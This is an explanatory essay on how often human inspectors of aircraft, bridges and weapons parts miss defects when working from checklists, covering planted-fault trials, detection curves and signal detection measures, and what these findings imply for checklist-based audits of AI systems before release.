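# How reliable human inspectors are at checking complex systems against checklists, and what that means for AI audits before deployment

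## What inspectors do, and the ways an inspection can be wrong

An inspection is a direct examination of a thing to find its defects. People inspect aircraft, bridges, food plants and weapons parts, usually with a checklist, a written list of items to examine or confirm. In aviation the checklist is normally part of a job card, the sheet that sets out which area to examine, how, and for what. Inspectors rely mostly on their senses. The *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) puts the visual share of inspections on large transport aircraft at over 80 percent. It describes a trial on a retired Boeing 737 sponsored by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. In visual inspections, inspectors also shake parts, listen to them, feel for looseness and sometimes sniff.

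Inspectors also miss things. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the typical error rate on complex tasks at 20 to 30 percent, and says that the engineers who write inspection procedures too often assume 100 percent accuracy. Anyone who plans to have people check an AI system against a list before its release could easily make the same assumption.

### Inspection, audit and test

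People use the words "inspection", "test" and "audit" loosely, and even the official definitions overlap. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines an inspection as an examination that ends in a judgement on whether an object meets its requirements. Those requirements can be detailed, or general enough that the inspector applies them by professional judgement. A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand.

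In an inspection, for example, an airline inspector might climb into a wheel well with a flashlight and a mirror and check the landing-gear fittings for cracks and corrosion.

An auditor who visits a food manufacturer has a different job and may never examine the food itself. The company wants a certificate that its food-safety management meets an international standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes how the certifying body compares the company's written policies and procedures with the standard, then continually audits whether the company follows them.

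Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested AI models before their release. A tester might send a model a fixed set of requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it fulfils. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the two bodies' testing identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release.

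Inspection, testing and auditing overlap in practice. An inspector who is unsure about a mark asks for a test, and an auditor may read test results or inspect something directly. But they rely on different evidence. The inspector has the thing itself, the tester has a measurement, and the auditor has whatever the organisation keeps and is willing to show, which can include records, interviews, test results and sometimes the thing itself. So an auditor can make all the mistakes an inspector can, and can also be misled by a bad document.

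Colin Drury, an ergonomist whose studies of inspectors go back to the 1960s, writes in his section of See and colleagues' paper that "the whole field of auditing is merely inspection applied to systems". If he is right, we can learn a good deal about auditors from decades of trials on inspectors. But he makes the remark in passing, without evidence, and auditors may not know as clearly what they are looking for. A rivet hole in an aircraft either has a crack or does not, and inspectors know what a crack is, whereas a flaw in an AI system, or in the way a company makes its safety decisions, may have no agreed description until somebody happens to find it.

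### Along a row of rivets

An aircraft inspector's job card might cover a fuselage seam where a line of rivets holds two overlapping sheets of skin together. A crack can start at the edge of a rivet hole, under the rivet's head, and nobody can see it until it has grown past the head. The AviationPros trade article *Is the Glass Half Empty or Half Full?* splits the inspector's task into five parts: reading the card, getting access to the area, searching, deciding, and responding to what she has found. Searching and deciding are the hard parts, and most of the research concerns them.

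She puts the flashlight beam on the first rivet. Her eyes move in quick jumps with short stops between them, and at each stop she takes in only a limited area. She is looking for an indication, which is any mark that might be a sign of a defect, such as a thin dark line running out from the rivet head. She notices nothing and moves on. If the rivet is sound, she was right to move on. If it has a visible crack, she has made a search error, meaning she missed a defect because she didn't notice the indication.

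At the second rivet she notices a line. She stops, tilts the light, looks from another angle, and compares the line with what a crack should look like. This is the decision stage. She concludes that the line is a scratch and moves on. If it was a crack, she has made a decision error, meaning that she misjudged a sign she had noticed. At the third rivet she examines another line in the same way, concludes that it is a crack, and puts a numbered sticker beside it. If she is right, this is a hit. If the rivet is sound, she has made a false call, which is also a decision error.

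A miss can therefore come from either search or decision, while a false call can come only from decision. The FAA's researchers point out that training people to search takes quite different techniques from training them to decide, so improving an inspection depends on knowing which stage failed. A clearer definition of a crack, for example, does little to help an inspector who never looks at the spot where the crack is.

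The two kinds of miss are hard to tell apart because they leave the same result. The researchers mapped the cracks in a set of panels, then filmed inspectors checking them. When an inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or his head for another view, they counted that as the start of a decision. They scored a missed crack as a search error if he had not paused this way at the rivet, and as a decision error if he had. The method is sensible but a little crude, because an inspector who glimpsed a crack and dismissed it without pausing would be counted as never having seen it. The researchers also concede that they could not track several rounds of looking and judging at a single rivet.

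### Hits, misses and false calls

In a hypothetical inspection, a row has 100 fasteners, of which 10 are cracked and 90 are sound. The inspector reports 12 as cracked, of which 7 are cracked and 5 are sound.

| | Cracked (10) | Sound (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports a crack | 7 hits | 5 false calls |
| Inspector reports nothing | 3 misses | 85 correct passes |

Her hit rate, the share of cracked fasteners she reported, is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. Her false-call rate, the share of sound fasteners she reported, is 5 out of 90, or about 6 percent.

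The percentage of correct judgments is a poor measure of an inspector when defects are rare, because it mostly reflects how many fasteners were sound to begin with. The inspector was right about 7 cracked fasteners and 85 sound ones, so she scored 92 percent. A colleague who passed all 100 without looking would score 90 percent, only two points lower, although he would miss all ten cracks and she missed three. If 10 fasteners in 1,000 were cracked, he would score 99 percent.

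The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A miss can let a defective part through to its next user, while a false call adds expense and waste, as See and colleagues note. The expense depends on what happens after the report. In the FAA trial, inspectors often made a call to request a follow-up check with an eddy-current instrument, which finds cracks by inducing electric currents in the metal. A false call of that sort leads to a second inspection, which is much less expensive than scrapping a good part.

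These costs affect the inspector's reporting threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before she reports a defect. Suppose that two of her three misses were search errors and that the third was a crack she saw but mistook for a scratch. If she lowers her threshold and reports every mark she notices, she catches the third crack and her hit rate rises to 80 percent. But she also reports all the real scratches, say on 20 sound fasteners, which raises her false-call rate to 22 percent. However low she sets the threshold, she cannot reach 10 out of 10, because she never saw the other two cracks. If she instead reports only unmistakable defects, she might end up with 5 hits and one false call.

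With the same eyesight and the same row of fasteners, an inspector can find more cracks by reporting them more readily, but she will also make more false calls. Her hit rate is therefore weak evidence of her skill without her false-call rate. Two inspectors in the FAA trial found 69 and 73 of the 117 cracks on the mapped panels, but the first made 2 false calls and the second made 40. The researchers took this as a sign that the inspectors were applying different criteria.

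### What a checklist adds, and what a tick can mean

A checklist fixes in advance what inspectors look at, and it records who checked each item, so someone can answer for the work if a crack turns up later. Without one, each inspector chooses what to look at, and nobody else can tell afterwards what was checked.

A fixed scope can be the wrong scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the inspector checks the cord.

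A tick beside a checklist line such as "fasteners, row 14" looks the same on paper in three different cases. The inspector may have examined the row, and the row was sound. She may have examined it badly, making search errors, decision errors or both. Or she may have skipped some or all of it.

The last case does not require dishonesty. One inspector in the FAA trial tended to look at each job card just before he began and not pick it up again. He said he had finished one card after a rather short time, and the monitor's obvious disbelief prompted him to reread it. He had done the detailed inspections but had not covered the whole area assigned for general inspection. He returned to the job and reported three more defects. If nobody had been watching, he would presumably have signed the card in good faith.

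Ambiguous wording causes a milder form of the same problem. The cards in the trial marked out areas by body stations, which are numbered positions along the fuselage. When told to inspect "from BS639 to BS727", some inspectors examined only the inward-facing sides of the two boundary frames and others examined both frames completely, though all of them would have ticked the same line.

Even a close observer may not be able to tell why an inspector did not report a defect. All twelve inspectors in the trial reported a frame that had broken in two, but only four reported the crack in the fail-safe attachment at the bottom of that frame. At least one inspector moved on from the broken frame, reasoning that the mechanics would have to splice all of it anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the others who did not report the crack had not looked at the attachment, had not seen the crack,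 or had not bothered to report something that the repair would replace. The researchers had two monitors in the hangar and a video of the work, so they knew much more than someone who has only the signed card.

### An AI audit before release

A pre-deployment AI audit examines an AI system and its developer's safety practices before release. In the form that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditors are independent experts from private firms and non-profit organisations, with no stake in the result. They test the system, examine how the developer trained it and protects it from theft, review governance records and interview staff. They then report what they covered, what they concluded and why, how much assurance the work supports, and what the company should change. The board and executives get the full text, and the public may get a summary or a redacted version. This is largely a proposal,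 and when Brundage and colleagues wrote, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who gave deeper access usually did so under private contracts, with substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors could publish. Audits also vary in depth, and the laws that require them differ.

Brundage and colleagues list the danger that auditing will decay into a "checkbox exercise" as one of the most urgent challenges for their plan. Any buyer, regulator or board member who receives a completed checklist therefore has to judge how much confidence it justifies.

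In the invented row of fasteners, each fastener had a 10 percent chance of being cracked before the inspection. Of the 88 that the inspector passed, 3 are cracked, so her signature lowers the chance for a passed fastener to about 3.4 percent. We can calculate this only because the example gives the true number of cracks. A real job card would show 12 reports and 88 passes whether she had missed no cracks or thirty. To measure her hit rate, someone has to have her inspect a row where the locations of the cracks are already known.

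## Measuring how many defects inspectors miss

In a planted-fault trial, inspectors examine items with defects that only the experimenter knows about. The experimenter compares their reports with the list of actual defects and counts hits, misses and false calls. It is easy to design a trial that accidentally measures something else.

### Building a trial

To measure how many faults inspectors miss, an experimenter has to know where every fault is. The FAA's researchers had two sources of faults. One was a set of manufactured panels from an earlier study, which copied a 737's fuselage seam and had cracks of known length at some of the rivets. The other was the retired 737, which had developed many cracks over more than 46,000 flights.

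The aircraft was more realistic than the panels, but nobody had a full list of its defects. Of the 64 flaws the researchers scored on it, 49 were cracks that at least one of the twelve inspectors had found. A crack that all twelve missed never got onto the list, whereas on the panels it would have counted as twelve misses. The aircraft results therefore probably overstate how well the inspectors did.

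A trial should also score inspectors only on faults they are able to find. A crack that extends less than 0.05 inch from a rivet's shank stays almost entirely under the rivet's head, so the FAA's team did not score cracks that short. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at Purdue University in Indiana that partly used weathering steel, which bridge owners leave unpainted because its own rust protects it. On a working bridge, traffic keeps flexing a crack, so its surface stays fresh. The Purdue specimens carried no traffic, and rust slowly formed across the cracks. Eleven inspectors found 11 percent of them on average, six found none, and the team dropped that part of the trial. The 11 percent is not much use as an estimate of how well inspectors find cracks in weathering steel on working bridges.

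A trial also needs sound items, and Campbell and colleagues recommend using more of them than cracked ones. Without sound items, a trial can't measure false calls, and an inspector who reports every item as cracked gets a perfect score.

Test conditions should resemble the job. The Purdue team hung steel girder sections from a frame 25 feet above the ground, laid a wooden deck over them for shade and placed braces where they would get in the inspectors' way. The inspectors worked from a lift that bounced, in safety equipment that restricted their movement. They all received the same instructions, saw the specimens in the same order and signed an agreement not to discuss the course with other inspectors. The FAA's inspectors worked in a dim hangar with a standard toolbox, and the researchers asked them to take as long as they would at their usual workplace.

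It also helps to write down the procedure before the trial. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities Vol. II* (Spencer, 1993) set out the protocol for a trial of eddy-current inspectors two years before the results came out. The FAA's team also had detailed protocols for its trial of visual inspectors, but changed the order of the panels halfway through. The first six inspectors began with a long panel that had few cracks. They worked very slowly, and the researchers concluded that they were unsure what to look for. They tended to speed up after seeing the first large crack on the smaller panels, where cracks were more common, so the researchers had the last six inspectors start with those. A few practice examples at the start might have made the change unnecessary.

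The experimenter should also set the scoring rules in advance. Some rivets on the panels had a crack on each side, and one inspector mostly put his sticker on the rivet without saying how many cracks he saw. The scoring rule determines whether he gets credit for one crack or two, which affects the results.

### Twelve inspectors and 117 cracks

The twelve inspectors in the FAA trial came from four airlines and had between 4 and 15 years' experience of visual inspection. Each spent two days on ten job cards. The panels had 38.5 feet of seam in total, with 117 cracks long enough to see and 382 crack-free sites where an inspector could make a false call.

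In another task, the inspectors checked 98 tie-clips, which are small structural fittings, in the roof of the 737's cabin. Eddy-current checks confirmed cracks in 24 of them. The table gives each inspector's results on both tasks.

| Inspector | Panel cracks found (of 117) | Panel false calls (of 382) | Cracked tie-clips found (of 24) | Tie-clip false calls (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 9 | 20 | 6 |
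| 2 | 22 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 10 | not done | not done |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 21 | 12 |
| 5 | 57 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 73 | 40 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 | 69 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 8 | 53 | 26 | 14 | 2 |
| 9 | 77 | 29 | 18 | 4 |
| 10 | 37 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 11 | 45 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 12 | 50 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

The inspectors each found between 22 and 77 of the cracks in the panels, with an average of 54, or 46 percent. They each made between 2 and 40 false calls. Inspector 3's score is partly an artefact, because he marked rivets instead of cracks, and 17 cracks not counted in his score were at rivets he had marked.

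A good result on one task did not predict a good result on another. Inspector 9 found the most cracks on the panels but the fewest flaws on the aircraft, 10 of 64. He seems to have been the inspector who disliked awkward positions and kept his distance from the structure, which the researchers thought partly explained his low aircraft count. Inspector 2 found the fewest cracks on the panels but 34 flaws on the aircraft, tied for the most. The researchers found no significant correlation between the panel results and the tie-clip results. An airline that tested its inspectors only on panels would have rated Inspector 9 its best and might have sent Inspector 2 for retraining.

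An inspector's willingness to report a defect may change with the task. On the panels, Inspector 6 made more false calls than any other inspector, but on the tie-clips he made only one and missed half the cracks.

Other studies also found large differences between inspectors. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) cites earlier work in the US Air Force and the nuclear-power industry in which individual proficiency varied widely. In *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, Wenner and Spencer had 42 inspectors check six areas of a 737. The inspectors varied widely in how long they took and how many calls they made.

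The FAA's researchers point out that many of the cracks in their trial were smaller than the size that manufacturers and airlines count on inspectors to find when they set inspection schedules. The trial therefore doesn't show that airline inspectors miss half of all dangerous cracks. The researchers write that for many of the small cracks, the better question is how a few inspectors managed to find them at all. An experimenter can raise the hit rate by planting longer cracks.

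### The detection curve

For this reason researchers usually report the probability of detection as a curve, which gives the chance that an inspector reports a crack of a given length. A common form is

POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ)

where a is the length of the crack and ln a is its natural logarithm. Φ turns a number into a probability: Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1.28) is 90 percent. The value of μ fixes the length at which the inspector finds half the cracks. The value of σ fixes how quickly the chance rises as cracks get longer, and a small σ means a steep curve.

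Two points are enough to draw the curve. Inspector 1 had a 50 percent chance of finding a crack 0.10 inch long and a 90 percent chance at 0.20 inch, so his μ is ln 0.10 and his σ is ln(0.20/0.10)/1.28, or about 0.54. His chance of finding a crack 0.15 inch long is therefore Φ(ln(0.15/0.10)/0.54) = Φ(0.75), or about 77 percent.

Inspector 2 had a 50 percent chance of detecting a 0.32-inch crack and reached 90 percent only at 0.95 inch, so his σ is about 0.85. His chance of detecting the same 0.15-inch crack is Φ(ln(0.15/0.32)/0.85) = Φ(−0.89), or about 19 percent. If both men check a rivet with that crack, Inspector 2 will probably miss it and the other will probably report it.

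Using the logarithm of crack length is an assumption. The FAA's researchers call their method "probit" and refer readers to the earlier eddy-current study for details, but they don't state whether they fitted the length or its logarithm. Inspector 2's result depends much more on the shape of the curve than Inspector 1's does. Fitting plain length would raise Inspector 2's chance from 19 to 36 percent, but lower Inspector 1's only from 77 to 74 percent. It would also give Inspector 2 a 26 percent chance of finding a crack of zero length, so the logarithm is the more sensible choice.

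The FAA researchers' main results are 90 percent lengths of 0.16 to 0.36 inch for eleven of the inspectors and 0.91 inch for the twelfth, Inspector 2. These figures leave out any crack that an inspector missed at a rivet where he had reported another one. If those cracks count as misses, the range becomes 0.18 to 0.46 inch, with Inspector 2 at 0.95. Most inspectors' figures hardly change, but Inspector 8's rises from 0.26 to 0.46 inch because two of the cracks he missed were extremely large, having grown from neighbouring rivets until they met. Either rule is defensible. The difference might not matter to an airline that would replace the whole area after one report, but it certainly matters to one that would repair only the reported crack.

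For comparison, a typical eddy-current inspection of the same panels reached 90 percent at around 0.10 inch.

A detection curve applies only to the task it was measured on. When the researchers pooled all the inspectors' results on the panels, the crack length for 50 percent detection was 0.13 inch, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.14. When they fitted the same kind of curve to cracks from all over the aircraft, they got 4.5 inches, with an interval of 2 to 72 inches. The second estimate is useless in practice because length explained very little of why some cracks on the aircraft were harder to find than others. Length explained most of that difference on the panels, where every crack ran out from under a rivet on bare metal at a known spot.

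### Failing to notice and failing to report

The inspectors' misses on the panels were a mixture of search errors and decision errors, and the video analysis gives a rough way to separate them. An inspector reports a crack only if he notices an indication and then judges it to be a crack, so

hit rate = search success × decision hit rate

Search success is the share of cracked rivets at which the inspector paused for a closer look. The decision hit rate is the share of those rivets that he then reported.

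The researchers could analyse the tapes of eleven inspectors, who paused at between 44 and 69 percent of the cracked rivets. Inspector 7 paused at 53 percent and reported every one, so his hit rate was also 53 percent. Inspector 2 paused at 49 percent, a higher share than five of his colleagues, but reported only 44 percent of those, so his hit rate was about 20 percent.

If Inspector 2 learned to judge indications perfectly, his hit rate would rise to 49 percent, but Inspector 7 would gain nothing from the same training because he already reported every crack he noticed. The researchers thought the cracks in the panels did not look the way Inspector 2 expected. This fits his record on the aircraft, where he found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws. The researchers concluded that every inspector needed help with search and only a few needed help with decisions.

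### Ability and threshold

In the tie-clip results, Inspector 1 found 20 of the 24 cracked clips and made 6 false calls, while Inspector 6 found only 12 and made 1. Inspector 1 may be better at telling a cracked clip from a sound one, or he may just be more willing to report a crack.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements made on uncertain evidence, offers a way to separate the two. It treats each clip as giving the inspector some amount of evidence of a crack. Sound clips give varying amounts, which form one bell curve, and cracked clips form another bell curve further up the scale. The inspector reports any clip whose evidence exceeds his threshold. His sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

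d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-call rate)

Here z is Φ in reverse. It turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve.

Inspector 1's hit rate was 20 out of 24, or 83 percent, and z(0.83) is 0.97. His false-call rate was 6 out of 74, or 8 percent, and z(0.08) is −1.40. His d′ is therefore about 2.4. Inspector 6's hit rate was half, so its z is 0. His false-call rate was 1 out of 74, which has a z of −2.21, so his d′ is about 2.2.

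On this measure the two men were almost equally good at telling cracked clips from sound ones, and they differed mainly in threshold. The theory predicts that Inspector 6 would have found about 19 of the 24 cracks if he had made as many false calls as Inspector 1. His employer could probably get most of that improvement by telling him that a false call leads only to an eddy-current check.

Inspector 2 found 19 cracked clips with one false call, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. He found seven more cracks than Inspector 6 without making more false calls, so a different threshold cannot explain the difference between them.

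These numbers are imprecise. One more false call by Inspector 6 would have lowered his d′ from 2.2 to 1.9, so the small gap between him and Inspector 1 doesn't show that either is better at telling defects from non-defects.

The theory also treats every miss as a misjudgement of evidence the inspector considered, but in a search error he never notices the crack. On the panels, Inspector 6 found 73 cracks with 40 false calls, and Inspector 7 found 69 with 2. Their d′ values are about 1.6 and 2.8, but this gap may not reflect a difference in ability. According to the video analysis, both men reported every crack they paused over, and Inspector 6 also reported every sound rivet he paused over. He may have been able to tell a scratch from a crack as well as Inspector 7 could, but preferred to have doubtful rivets checked with the eddy-current machine. When inspectors never notice half the cracks,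 d′ cannot settle this, and video of them working helps.

### Bridges and weapons parts

In the Purdue trial, 30 bridge inspectors spent an average of just over four hours each looking for 70 cracks in painted steel, ranging from half an inch to more than five inches long. The researchers had grown some of the cracks by loading the steel repeatedly and had cut others at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. The best inspector found 60 of the 70. Even the shortest crack was longer than the length at which eleven of the twelve aircraft inspectors reached 90 percent detection on the FAA's panels, so a 90 percent length from one trial can't be applied to another.

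The first eleven inspectors also did a routine inspection from the ground, where they could use binoculars. They found 4 percent of the cracks on average, though the girders' bottom flanges hid some cracks completely. One inspector spent over an hour and found five cracks but made 22 false calls. The team then dropped this part too, concluding that inspectors on the ground can judge the general condition of the steel but cannot find fatigue cracks.

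*Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* (2020), the journal article on the trial, reports significant correlations between an inspector's detection rate and the temperature, the time taken, experience and training. These correlations can be real but weak. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, her dissertation on the same trial, Campbell found that individual characteristics and conditions explained only a small part of the variation, so an owner would have trouble choosing good inspectors from their records. Her main recommendation is to qualify bridge inspectors by testing how they perform.

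*Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) reports an earlier, larger study by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees the American bridge inspection programme. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 states examined the same bridges. Much of their job was to rate the condition of each component on a standard scale, so the results show how far inspectors agree as well as what they find. UTRC, a university transport research centre, summarises the ratings as broadly spread, with four or five different values for each component. If five inspectors give one bridge deck five different ratings, at least four of them are wrong, but only a trial with known defects can show which ones.

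*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, tested the people who inspect weapons parts. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical for both detonation and safety, and the possible defects included creases, tears and fingerprints. Inspectors trained on the task until they reached 90 percent accuracy. They then judged 100 tabs, followed by 40 that an earlier inspector had not been fully confident about. For each tab, they decided whether it was defective, named any defects and rated their confidence, thinking aloud as they worked. Each tab took about a minute.

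*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports results for 82 inspectors. They rejected 85 percent of the defective items, well above the hit rates on the FAA's panels, but they also rejected 35 percent of the good ones. Together, these averages give a d′ of about 1.4, lower than that of Inspector 6, who had found only half the cracked tie-clips. This does not show that the weapons inspectors were worse at their jobs, since telling a bad crease from an acceptable one may be harder. But much of their 85 percent hit rate comes from a low threshold for rejecting items, and a factory that worked this way would scrap about a third of its good parts.

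### Where "20 to 30 percent" comes from

See and colleagues quote an error rate of 20 to 30 percent for complex tasks, compared with a minimum of about 1 error in 1,000 for very simple decisions to accept or reject an item. The 20 to 30 percent range comes from a 1975 book edited by Colin Drury and J. G. Fox, which is older than all the trials described above. See's 2014 presentation gives the same range as a finding of her review of research since the 1950s, but that research includes the 1975 book, so the two citations may not be independent.

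It is often unclear what counts as an error. See and colleagues use the term for both misses and false calls, and say that misses are much more frequent. See compares her 85 percent hit rate with an "industry average of 80%", which suggests that the 20 percent refers to missed defects. That reading makes the most sense. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 fasteners, of which 10 are cracked, and misjudges 20 percent of them. At most 10 of his 200 errors can be misses, so he sends at least 190 good fasteners for a second check, which few employers would tolerate for long.

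A miss rate of 20 to 30 percent fits some trials and not others. The inspectors missed 30 percent of the cracked tie-clips on average, but individuals missed between 3 and 12 of the 24. The average miss rate was 54 percent on the panels and 15 percent in the weapons trial. In See's preliminary figures for the weapons trial, accuracy ranged from about 10 to 90 percent depending on the type of defect. The 20 to 30 percent range is a reasonable warning against assuming that inspectors catch everything, but it is a poor basis for calculations about a particular inspection because the miss rate depends heavily on the defects, the task and the person.

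### How many planted faults a trial needs

Suppose an employer wants evidence that an inspector finds at least 90 percent of cracks of a certain kind. She plants 29 of them, and he finds them all. If his true detection rate were 90 percent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9 to the 29th power, or about 0.047, and it would be smaller if his true rate were lower. A perfect score therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 28 cracks, the chance would be 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 cutoff.

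If the inspector misses a planted fault, a longer trial is needed to support the same claim. The table gives the smallest number of planted faults needed to support each of three detection rates at 95 percent confidence.

| Detection rate to support | Faults needed if he misses none | Faults needed if he misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

Before the trial starts, she has to choose the number of faults and the number of misses she will allow. If she keeps adding faults until the score looks good enough, the confidence level no longer holds.

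The test is also hard to pass. An inspector who finds 95 percent of these cracks has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29, and one who finds 99 percent has a 75 percent chance. So an inspector who misses a crack has failed to show that he finds more than 90 percent, but he may still do so.

The calculation assumes that the inspector is equally likely to find each fault. If the employer spreads 29 faults over the eight defect types of the weapons trial, there are fewer than four of each on average, and a perfect score supports the 90 percent claim only for that mixture. The inspector could still often miss a type that makes up a small part of it. A detection curve partly avoids this problem by using cracks of every length to estimate the chance of finding a crack of each length, but the estimates depend on the curve having the right shape.

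Finding 29 out of 29 faults also doesn't measure false calls, since an inspector who reports every item as faulty would get the same result. If an inspector checks 29 sound items and reports none, the same arithmetic supports a false-call rate of no more than 10 percent. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of fault, so it applies equally to auditors who look for flaws planted in an AI model.

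Comparing groups of inspectors takes larger samples, because individuals differ so much. In the FAA trial, the median 90 percent crack length was about 0.26 inch. The researchers calculated that a second group of twelve would need a median below 0.19 inch or above 0.35 to count as different, even at a lenient 90 percent confidence level. If a new training course improved detection by a tenth, a trial of that size would almost certainly fail to show it.

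Having the same people work under each condition removes much of this problem. The FAA's researchers did this with 24 inspectors and mechanics to test a flashlight lens that spreads the beam more evenly. Each person searched the cracked panels with the old lens and the new one, in dim light and in bright light. The average detection rate was between 45 and 49 percent in all four conditions, and neither the lens nor the lighting made a significant difference. The researchers concluded that any effect the lens had on this task was not large.

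## Writing a checklist that directs attention

Most of the inspectors in the FAA trial needed more help with search than with judgement. A checklist can provide some of that help because its author can tell inspectors where to look and what to look for. It can also make the search worse if it leads inspectors to concentrate on one spot and miss a defect a few inches away.

### Cracks drawn on the card

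Each job card in the FAA trial called for a general inspection of an area and detailed inspections of certain parts within it. The twelve inspectors used the cards in three ways. Some read the card just before they started and did not look at it again. Others kept it nearby and reviewed it at the end to confirm they had covered everything. The most studious read it closely at the aircraft, compared its drawings with the structure and kept referring back to it.

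Two of the cards described a typical crack, and the retired 737 had a crack in each of those places. One, about an inch long, was in a support structure and visible to anyone who looked straight up. Ten of the twelve inspectors reported it. The other, probably 8 to 11 inches long, ran along a stiffener on a bulkhead, but other parts hid all except 2 or 3 inches of it. Seven inspectors did not report it, although the drawing on the card marked its exact location. One of the five who did, who used his cards a great deal, said the drawing had made him search that spot harder.

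The researchers blame the seven misses partly on poor use of the card. They may be right, but they acknowledge that twelve inspectors divided among three habits are too few to prove it. The crack was also very hard to find. Even X-rays or an eddy-current instrument would almost certainly not have detected it unless someone first took the stiffener apart. And because every inspector had the same card, we can't tell from the trial how many would have found the crack without the drawing.

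Some of the drawings were poor. One showed the landing-gear wheel well from a viewpoint that is impossible in an assembled aircraft, so the inspector had to rotate the picture in his head and add the missing structure, which people are bad at. The researchers recommend photographs of the area as the inspector will see it, and drawings that include whatever blocks the view.

A checklist author who names a typical defect passes on what other inspectors have found. The inspectors in the trial got most of this knowledge from their own experience and from colleagues, and it seems to have helped them. Eleven of the twelve found a matching pair of cracks on the left and right sides of the aircraft, and most of them knew that the area typically cracks.

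### The crack five inches away

All twelve inspectors reported the 737's broken frame, but only three reported a second crack about five inches above the break. The second crack was three-quarters of an inch long and clearly visible.

The researchers suggest that the break caught some inspectors' attention immediately, so they may have searched the area around it less closely. Others may have expected the mechanics to repair the whole frame, like the inspector who moved on for that reason. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A distracted inspector needs a prompt to go back and finish the area, while one who expects a full repair needs to know how completely to list the damage.

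An unreported crack does no harm if the mechanics replace everything around it. Almost all the inspectors said that where corrosion was as bad as the worst on this aircraft, they would normally write up the whole area, and the researchers accepted that this would have led to an adequate repair. But the inspector has to guess the repair correctly, because if the mechanics only patch the reported damage, the aircraft may fly again with the unreported crack. A checklist could remove the guesswork with a line such as "list every crack within 12 inches of any crack you report", though inspectors would then record some damage that the repair would have removed anyway.

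Inspectors can also miss a defect because they are concentrating on one they expect to find. One man knew from experience where a certain crack should be and fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, but he missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above the spot. The monitors saw several more cases of this "tunnel vision", though not always with a flaw nearby. Other inspectors stopped to mark and describe an obvious defect, then forgot which parts of the area they had already searched.

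The researchers still thought that knowing the typical problems helped inspectors more than it hurt them, which favours naming likely defects on the card over naming only the area. But an item that names only the area has the advantage of not steering the inspector to one spot. To get some of both benefits, a checklist writer can use two items with separate signatures, one for the typical crack and another for everything around it. The second item gives the inspector a reason to look beyond the usual spot. Nobody tested this arrangement in the trial, so it is only an inference from the defects inspectors missed.

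A checklist's writer can also split an item by type of defect. Some inspectors searched an area first for cracks and then for corrosion. Laboratory studies cited by the FAA's researchers suggest that people search more slowly for several kinds of target than for one, although intensive training may remove the difference. Searching separately for each defect might therefore take less than twice as long as searching for both at once, but it would still take longer.

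### Answering without looking

Airline pilots run through checklists on every flight. They know where each switch is, so they have almost no searching to do, but they still miss things. Usually one pilot reads out an item, such as "landing gear", and the other checks it and gives a standard reply, in this case "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked in place.

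In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) describe observing 42 crews on 72 flights at an American airline. They were writing after two accidents in which crews had taken off without extending the flaps, an item that belongs on any takeoff checklist. They point out that an ordinary paper card has no way to mark which items a crew has finished or put off, so a crew that stops to answer the radio has to remember where it was.

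Twenty years later, Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines for a NASA-sponsored study (Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*). He tried to record every departure from written procedure, however small, and recorded 194 that involved checklists.

| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used the checklist to do the work instead of to confirm it afterwards | 48 |
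| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incorrectly or incompletely | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Ran the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the checklist | 13 |

The counts are approximate. Berman was the only observer, and he judged whether a pilot was looking at a switch by the direction of the pilot's head. He could not tell when a pilot faced the correct panel without registering what it showed.

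One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses in total, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews made these errors on well under 1 percent of opportunities. But that figure mostly reflects flights on which the switches were already in the right position. A better measure of a checklist is how often crews using it catch a switch in the wrong position. The crews configured a system incorrectly 62 times, and somebody noticed and corrected the mistake 32 times. Some of these systems were on a checklist, and in those cases the crew overlooked the same error twice.

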